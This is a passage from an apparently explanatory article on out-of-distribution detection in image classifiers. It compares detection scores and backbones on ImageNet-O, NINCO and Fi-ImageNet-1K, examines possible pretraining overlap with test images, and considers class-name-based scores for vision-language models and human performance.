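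Pretraining doesn't reliably close the gap between the two kinds of score, though. On BiT, the gap between energy and Mahalanobis grows from 30 points to 46. On SwinV2-B, the two scores are level without pretraining, and energy is 28 points better with it. Uneven feature lengths, which caused the same problem for SwinV2-B on NINCO, may also explain this result. Whether feature-based scores lead on ImageNet-O depends on the backbone.

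### Had the networks already seen these images?

ImageNet-O's images come from ImageNet-21K, and five of the eight backbones in the 2026 comparison were trained on that collection with its labels. Their training data therefore probably included most of these exact photographs, labeled with the correct names of the novel classes. *Natural Adversarial Examples* recommends training only on the 1,000 known classes, on the grounds that the test "becomes trivial" for models trained on ImageNet-21K.

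DINOv2 was probably trained on the ImageNet-O photographs too, but without their labels. Its training set combines curated collections, including ImageNet-21K, with similar pictures from the web. ResNet-50, the only backbone in the comparison with no pretraining beyond ImageNet-1K, does far worse than the rest.

But pretraining on ImageNet-21K doesn't make the test trivial. The original team's ResNet-50 reached an AUPR of only 21.9% with this pretraining, up from 16.2%. BiT with the same pretraining still accepts 82% of the cleaned images when scored by MSP. Fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K replaces the output layer with one for 1,000 classes, so the final classifier has no "T-Rex" output even if the network learned to recognise a T-Rex during pretraining. The features may still separate the two dinosaurs, but that helps detection only if the score uses the difference.

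A network's pretraining data may include the ImageNet-O photographs themselves or only other photographs of the same classes. If memorizing the photographs explained the gains, pretraining should help much more on ImageNet-O than on OpenImage-O, which came from a separate collection. Bitterwolf and colleagues' Mahalanobis results, also measured on cleaned samples, don't fit that pattern.

| Backbone | ImageNet-O, without → with pretraining | Errors removed | OpenImage-O, without → with pretraining | Errors removed |
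|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 78.0 → 29.1 | 63% | 35.1 → 9.5 | 73% |
| BiT | 67.6 → 33.3 | 51% | 60.3 → 16.0 | 73% |
| SwinV2-B | 77.0 → 68.0 | 12% | 31.0 → 22.3 | 28% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 87.1 → 56.3 | 35% | 39.1 → 14.4 | 63% |

Pretraining removed a larger share of the errors on OpenImage-O than on ImageNet-O in every case. The comparison is imperfect because OpenImage-O is easier and its remaining errors may be easier to fix. In percentage points, the ViT and ConvNeXt-B improved more on ImageNet-O.

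ImageNet-OOD provides a second check, since its images also come from ImageNet-21K, while nearly all of NINCO's come from elsewhere. In Rozumnyi and colleagues' results, ImageNet-OOD is harder than NINCO for all eight backbones, including those trained on its images. EVA02-L accepts 18.8% of ImageNet-OOD and 16.9% of NINCO. The two sets contain different classes, but if having trained on the photographs were a large advantage, at least some of the pretrained networks should do better on ImageNet-OOD than on NINCO.

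NINCO helps with exposure to the classes. Of its 64 classes, 55 have a counterpart in ImageNet-21K and 9 don't. Bitterwolf and colleagues saw no substantial difference between the two groups in how much pretraining helped, but their figures contain two opposite patterns. Averaged over seven architectures tested with and without pretraining, the FPR@95 fell by this much:

| Score | 55 classes with a counterpart | 9 classes without |
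|---|---|---|
| MSP | 14 points | 7 points |
| Mahalanobis | 14 points | 21 points |

The MSP row shows the pattern expected if exposure to the classes during pretraining helped, but the Mahalanobis row shows the opposite. Bitterwolf and colleagues advise caution because the groups differ in difficulty as well as size. One group has only nine classes, so a few unusual ones could produce either pattern. Still, these results give little support to the claim that Mahalanobis gains from pretraining mainly because the pretraining data included the novel classes.

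Labels from ImageNet-21K seem to help logit-based scores on ImageNet-O. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared two versions of a ViT pretrained with CLIP. One was fine-tuned directly on ImageNet-1K, and the other was first trained on about 12,000 ImageNet-21K classes. The extra stage lowered the FPR@95 of energy on the cleaned sample from 70.2% to 46.0%, but Mahalanobis stayed at about 61%. The extra stage may have helped because the network learned these particular novel classes, or because it learned finer distinctions in general. This comparison doesn't show which.

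A detector may also fail to use what a model knows about a novel class. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight vision-language models whose training data should have included many of the objects in ImageNet-O. When the models were given only the names of the 1,000 known classes, the MCM score accepted 60.8% of ImageNet-O images on average. Adding WordNet words and names of look-alike objects suggested by a language model, and using the NegLabel score, lowered this to 47.6%. Supplying the true names of the novel classes lowered it to 19.0%. The models were the same in every test, so they could already recognise many of the objects that the first detector accepted.

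Exposure to ImageNet-O images or their classes during pretraining may still improve detection. To measure the effect, one could pretrain the same network on ImageNet-21K three times: with all the images, without the 2,000 ImageNet-O photographs, and without any image of their classes. Until someone does this, the results for pretrained backbones show how well a detector rejects classes missing from the classifier's final label set, but they are weaker evidence of how well it rejects objects absent from pretraining.

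### After removing the known objects

About 20% of the ImageNet-O images that Bitterwolf and colleagues sampled show a known class. A detector that rejected every truly novel image but accepted the usual 95% of known-class images would have an FPR@95 of about 19%. EVA02-L's is slightly lower, at 18.0%. The full test set is therefore a poor way to compare detectors with scores this low, since a lower score may only mean that a detector rejects more images of known classes.

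On the 309 images that remained after cleaning, EVA02-L's FPR@95 is 12.3%, or 38 images, with a standard error of about 2 points. Together, the two figures imply that it accepts only about 40% of the images that contain a known object:

0.80 × 12.3% + 0.20 × 40% ≈ 18%

Many of these objects are probably small or in the background, so the novel object determines the score. Cleaning changes the results much less for weak detectors. For example, Energy on BiT without extra pretraining accepts 97.8% of the sample before cleaning and 97.7% after.

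ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen because they fooled a ResNet-50, is also no longer unusually hard for modern models. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran the same backbones on 13 other test sets. For ResNet-50, only SSB-hard has a higher FPR@95 than ImageNet-O. For EVA02-L, seven of the 13 do, although several of those figures are inflated by images that contain objects from the training classes. NINCO, which has no such images, also looks somewhat harder for EVA02-L than the cleaned ImageNet-O sample (16.9% against 12.3%), though that sample is small and the difference may be partly due to chance.

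## Novel classes that detectors still accept

EVA02-L rejects 83% of NINCO images at the usual threshold, but averages like this hide individual classes that a detector almost never rejects. A newer test set of mislabelled ImageNet images contains hundreds more novel images that today's detectors mostly accept.

### The hardest NINCO classes

Bitterwolf and colleagues list results for each of the 64 NINCO classes with their best detector, Mahalanobis on a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K. It accepts 27.5% of novel images on average, but few classes are close to that average. In more than 20 classes it accepts at most 5% of images, and it rejects every gramophone and sweet pea. In 17 other classes, which account for about 70% of the average, it accepts more than half.

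The Galápagos fur seal is the hardest class, with 89 of its 91 images accepted. The table shows the percentage of images that each of five scores accepts on this ViT, for the classes where Bitterwolf and colleagues name a known look-alike.

| Novel class | Known look-alike | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | ViM | kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | sea lion | 100 | 97 | 98 | 76 | 99 |
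| Cat-faced spider | barn spider | 90 | 96 | 91 | 91 | 100 |
| Donut | bagel | 81 | 80 | 84 | 74 | 97 |
| Chicken quesadilla | burrito | 86 | 97 | 73 | 82 | 99 |
| Spaghetti bolognese | carbonara | 67 | 49 | 69 | 51 | 100 |

On the first three classes, Mahalanobis is no real improvement on MSP, although its average over NINCO is 24 points lower. The difference comes from other classes, such as rosybells, a flowering plant, where MSP accepts 65% of the images and Mahalanobis accepts none.

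Some of these failures clearly come from the score. kNN accepts 99% of the images of French fries, while Mahalanobis accepts 3% using the same features. Mahalanobis accepts 80% of the images of high heels and 82% of those of glasses of milk, compared with 40% and 46% for ViM.

Changing the backbone moves some of the errors to other classes. On a pretrained ConvNeXt-B, Mahalanobis accepts 92% of long-tailed silverfish (an insect) and 97% of Windsor chairs, compared with 8% and 15% on the ViT. Energy on the same ConvNeXt accepts only 11% of the silverfish and 25% of the chairs. But the ConvNeXt does little better on the classes where the ViT fails, and with Mahalanobis it accepts every fur seal.

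An ImageNet-21K classifier labelled 92% of the fur seals correctly. The failing detector's ViT had also learned from ImageNet-21K labels, which include fur seals and doughnuts, before fine-tuning on the 1,000 known classes. A lack of exposure to these classes therefore can't explain the failure.

Some of these errors come from the test labels. Fort and colleagues examined the CIFAR-10 images that their ViT, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, scored as most in-distribution. The top two were a fox labelled "cat" and a kangaroo labelled "deer", and both animals are CIFAR-100 classes. The next were cars and trucks that resembled buses and streetcars. Many vans are labelled "automobile" in CIFAR-10, but the "bus" class in CIFAR-100 includes vans, so no detector could get all of these right. NINCO has far fewer such cases because people checked each image.

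### Novel images in the ImageNet validation set

Fi-ImageNet-1K, released in September 2026, takes its novel images from ImageNet-1K's own validation set. It builds on a relabelling project described in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). Seven trained annotators, none of them wildlife experts, went through all 50,000 validation images and marked every object of a known class that stood out on first viewing. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that 3.8% of the images showed no known class. The earlier *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) put the share of images with no known class at about 5%, but it left out most wild animals because their species are hard to label.

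An image without a known label isn't necessarily novel, because the annotators may have missed something or the picture may be too blurry to judge. Rozumnyi and colleagues therefore rechecked the 2,597 images to which the project had assigned no class. For each image, two annotators saw five kinds of evidence:

- a description from the language model GPT-5.4
- the results of a reverse image search
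- the original label
- the known classes that a vision-language model ranked closest to the image
- the classes that earlier annotators had often confused with the original label

When the two annotators disagreed, a third joined them, and they classified the image only if all three agreed. They confirmed 655 images as novel, found a known object in 962, and excluded the other 980 as ambiguous.

The 655 images cover 522 classes, and 58% show animals. In 358 of them, the object is closely related to its original label, such as a tayra (a South American relative of the weasel) labelled "weasel" or a diesel locomotive labelled "electric locomotive". The other 297 are looser matches, including a cloudy sky labelled "wool" and a hexagonal pattern labelled "honeycomb". All the images went through the same collection process as the images of known classes, so a detector is less likely to succeed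 by recognising a different style of photograph.

### Eight backbones and 21 scores

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested the same backbones and scores as on ImageNet-O. The lowest FPR@95 was 64.4%, from DINOv3-7B with relative Mahalanobis++, which computes the relative Mahalanobis score on features rescaled to length 1. The table gives FPR@95, then AUROC, for five scores on three of the backbones.

| Score | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | EVA02-L |
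|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.8 / 71.8 | 78.3 / 75.5 | 70.5 / 74.4 |
| Energy | 88.9 / 71.5 | 74.5 / 78.3 | 67.2 / 68.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 91.0 / 61.5 | 69.2 / 81.4 | 66.7 / 83.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 80.2 / 74.2 | 70.5 / 81.1 | 65.0 / 84.2 |
| kNN | 91.5 / 54.1 | 83.5 / 69.5 | 75.3 / 78.3 |

kNN on the ResNet-50 is only slightly better than guessing, with an AUROC of 54.1%. Relative Mahalanobis++ gets 74.2% from the same features, so they contain information that kNN doesn't use.

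A better backbone helps much less on Fi-ImageNet-1K than on NINCO. When each backbone uses its best-performing score, replacing the ResNet-50 with EVA02-L lowers the FPR@95 on NINCO from 59.4% to 16.9%, a relative reduction of 72%. On Fi-ImageNet-1K, the relative reduction is 19%.

On EVA02-L, with thresholds set to accept 95% of known images, energy accepts only 2 percentage points more novel images than relative Mahalanobis++, although its AUROC is 15 points lower. Most of that AUROC gap must come from stricter thresholds, which reject more than 5% of known images. For an operator willing to reject more known images, the advantage of relative Mahalanobis++ over energy would therefore be much larger than the 2-point difference in FPR@95.

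Some scores that did well in earlier tests do badly on Fi-ImageNet-1K. ASH had the best near-OOD result among the main scores on OpenOOD's ResNet-50, but here it accepts at least 86% of the novel images with every backbone. Plain Mahalanobis accepts 93.0% with DINOv3-7B. Rescaling the features lowers this to 74.8%, using the relative score lowers it to 70.2%, and doing both lowers it to 64.4%.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested 22 more classifiers, and none had a lower FPR@95. In seven pairs of classifiers with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining, the pretrained version was always better, by 4.7 points on average. Müller and Hein found that pretraining lowered the FPR@95 of Mahalanobis++ on NINCO by 18 to 25 points on three architectures.

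The set's small size doesn't explain why it is so hard. An FPR@95 of 65% on 655 images has a standard error of about 1.9 points, and EVA02-L does 16.8 points worse on this set than on the hardest of the 14 other test sets. Rozumnyi and colleagues drew 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of those 14 sets. For each set, the average result was within 0.13 points of the result on the full set.

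The sample is too small to rank the best performers, though. DINOv3-7B and EVA02-L differ by 0.6 points, and the two best scores on every backbone are within 2.8 points. As with ImageNet-O, the top figures are slightly inflated because each is the best of 21 scores.

### Images that had already fooled people

How these images were selected matters more than how many there are. ImageNet's creators searched the web for each class name and had people confirm the results. Every image in Fi-ImageNet-1K had therefore been returned by a search for a known class and wrongly confirmed by at least one person. ImageNet-O instead contains images to which a ResNet-50 assigned a known class with high confidence.

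Human selection gives a fairer test of the scores than ImageNet-O's filter because it doesn't use any of the scores to choose images. But the 64.4% still doesn't estimate how many novel images a detector would accept in use, because most novel objects a camera encounters won't be ones that people have already mistaken for a known class.

The training images probably contain similar mistakes, since they came from the same collection process. If 1.3% of them show novel objects, as in the validation set, that would be roughly 16,000 images. Some tayras may be labelled "weasel" in the training set, for example. A network trained on them would learn to treat tayras as weasels, and kNN might even find other tayras among a tayra's nearest neighbours. The image would then really resemble the training data, and the error would come from the training labels. One could measure the effect by finding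 and removing training images of the 522 novel classes, then retraining the same networks.

### Scores that use class names

Vision-language models allow a different kind of test, because one can change what the detector knows about novel classes without changing the network. These models convert both an image and a piece of text into vectors of length 1, which we can call **h** and **t**. A higher dot product **h**·**t** means a better match between the image and the text. Rozumnyi and colleagues turn it into a positive number,

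*a*(*x*, *t*) = exp(**h**·**t** / 0.01)

so an increase of 0.01 in the dot product multiplies *a* by about 2.7.

The MCM score uses only the names of the known classes. It is the share of the total that goes to the best match:

*S*(*x*) = max_c *a*(*x*, *t_c*) / Σ_c *a*(*x*, *t_c*)

NegLabel adds a list of other names, which it treats as novel, and measures the share that goes to all the known names together:

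*S*(*x*) = Σ_known *a*(*x*, *t*) / (Σ_known *a*(*x*, *t*) + Σ_added *a*(*x*, *t*))

Suppose a photograph of a tayra has a dot product of 0.30 with "weasel" and 0.27 with "mink", and its dot products with the other known names are too low to matter. The softmax weight of "mink" is then exp(−3), or 0.05, times that of "weasel". MCM is 1/1.05, or 0.95, so the detector would probably accept the image.

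Five thousand unrelated words, each with a dot product of 0.20, contribute only 0.23 in total, so the NegLabel score is still 0.82. If the list also includes "tayra", with a dot product of 0.33, that one name contributes 20.1 and the score falls to 0.05.

The original NegLabel method picks WordNet words that are as different as possible from the known class names, so its list is unlikely to include "tayra". Rozumnyi and colleagues instead asked GPT-5.4 for 20 look-alikes of each known class, such as "ticket kiosk" for "cash machine", which gave about 19,600 names. They also tried the existing method EOE, which asks a language model for 500 likely novel classes in one request, and a list of the 522 true names from the test set. These are the FPR@95 values on Fi-ImageNet-1K.

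| Names added to the known ones | Average of 8 models | CLIP-B/16 | SigLIP2-g |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (best of seven scores) | 77.8 | 87.0 | 71.8 |
| 5,000 WordNet words | 74.6 | 80.2 | 68.9 |
| 500 generated classes (EOE) | 70.2 | 79.7 | 64.6 |
| 20 generated look-alikes per class | 58.6 | 73.4 | 51.3 |
| The 522 true names | 13.8 | 33.6 | 6.0 |

With the generated look-alikes, SigLIP2-g accepts 51.3% of the images, 13 percentage points fewer than the best classifier trained on ImageNet-1K. This advantage doesn't hold on NINCO, where the eight models accept an average of 40.7% with the best usable list, which combines look-alikes with WordNet words, compared with 16.9% for EVA02-L.

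Close resemblance to a known class explains only part of why Fi-ImageNet-1K is hard. MCM accepts 83.1% of the images whose object is closely related to the original label and 75.6% of those whose object is less closely related. Both rates are higher than the 60.9% it accepts on NINCO. Images that people once mistook for a known class seem to be hard for these models too, even when the two classes aren't closely related.

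### Are the features good enough?

Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the models' features are sufficient to solve the test and that the list of names is what limits detection. The comparison largely supports this conclusion because, as in their ImageNet-O test, only the names changed, not the image features.

A list of the true names, though, gives the detector much more information than an ordinary user could supply, because it contains every novel class in the test and nothing else. A realistic list that included "tayra" would also include thousands of other names, and some would match photographs of known classes. That would lower the known images' scores, and the threshold would have to fall too.

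The experiments with longer lists show signs of this problem. On NINCO, raising the number of look-alikes per class from 5 to 60 lowered the FPR@95 from 49.9% to 40.6%. On Fi-ImageNet-1K, it stayed near 59% between 20 and 40 look-alikes per class and rose to 60.9% with the full list of about 74 per class. A useful next test would add the 522 true names to the 19,600 generated ones. If the FPR@95 stayed near 14%, the missing names would be the main obstacle, but if it rose a lot, finding the right names wouldn't be enough.

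The 13.8% also doesn't measure how often a model recognises the object, because an image of a tayra counts as correctly rejected if it matches "black-footed cat", another name on the list, better than it matches "weasel". The way the test set was built may make the true names look more effective than they are. The annotators used a GPT-5.4 description as evidence and left out images they couldn't name, so objects that AI models find hard to name may be underrepresented.

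The result applies to vision-language models, which learned from captions on a huge range of subjects. It doesn't show that a classifier fine-tuned on 1,000 classes still has the features to separate fur seals from sea lions. Fort and colleagues' experiments with example images are closer to that case. On their network fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, a classifier given 100 labelled images of each novel class had beaten Mahalanobis. Even one image per class raised the AUROC from 96.2% to 98.7%, though some of the gain may again come from differences between the two datasets.

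In 2021, Fort and colleagues used a score like NegLabel's and raised CLIP's AUROC from 69.5% to 94.7% by adding the ten CIFAR-10 class names. When they replaced those names with "the opposite of" followed by each known name, the AUROC fell to 61.4%, below the result with no added names. So the added text has to describe the novel images. For photographs of house numbers, adding the single word "number" raised the AUROC from 93.1% to 99.7%. A broad description can work for classes this different from the training classes, but "marine mammal" wouldn't separate a fur seal from a sea lion.

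Some users could supply fairly good names for unseen classes. An ecologist monitoring one region could list species that live nearby or have become invasive elsewhere, even if none are in the training data. There is no such list for a detector that must handle any kind of object.

### How well people do

Fort and colleagues' estimate of human performance, an AUROC of 96%, comes from three sessions in which they sorted 3,780 images themselves. The screen showed 20 images at a time, drawn at random from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and they clicked on those that belonged to one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. For yes-or-no answers like these,

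AUROC = (share of known images accepted + share of novel images rejected) / 2

so their result of 95.9% means an average error rate of about 4% over the two groups.

The known classes in this test came from CIFAR-10, so the human result should be compared with that of a detector trained on CIFAR-10. Fort and colleagues' best such detector reached an AUROC of 98.5%, which is higher than the human result. But the comparison favors the detector, because it gave each image a graded score, while the people could only answer yes or no. Their AUROC would probably have been higher if they had also rated how sure they were. The images are also only 32 by 32 pixels, so the human result is weak evidence of how well people would do on full-size photographs of seals.

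On full-size photographs, even trained people often misjudge whether an image is novel. The annotators in the relabelling project marked 474 validation images as containing no known class. When Rozumnyi and colleagues rechecked these with more evidence, they confirmed only 205 as novel and found a known object in 197. Volkov and colleagues describe a set of difficult images for which the language model GPT-4o gave a different answer from their annotators. After a second look, the annotators adopted the model's answer about half the time.

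These figures come from images chosen for their difficulty, so they don't give a human error rate to compare with the detectors' FPR@95. Testing new people on Fi-ImageNet-1K wouldn't give a fair comparison either. Its images were included because people had mislabelled them, so the set puts human judges at a disadvantage, much as ImageNet-O puts MSP on a ResNet-50 at a disadvantage.
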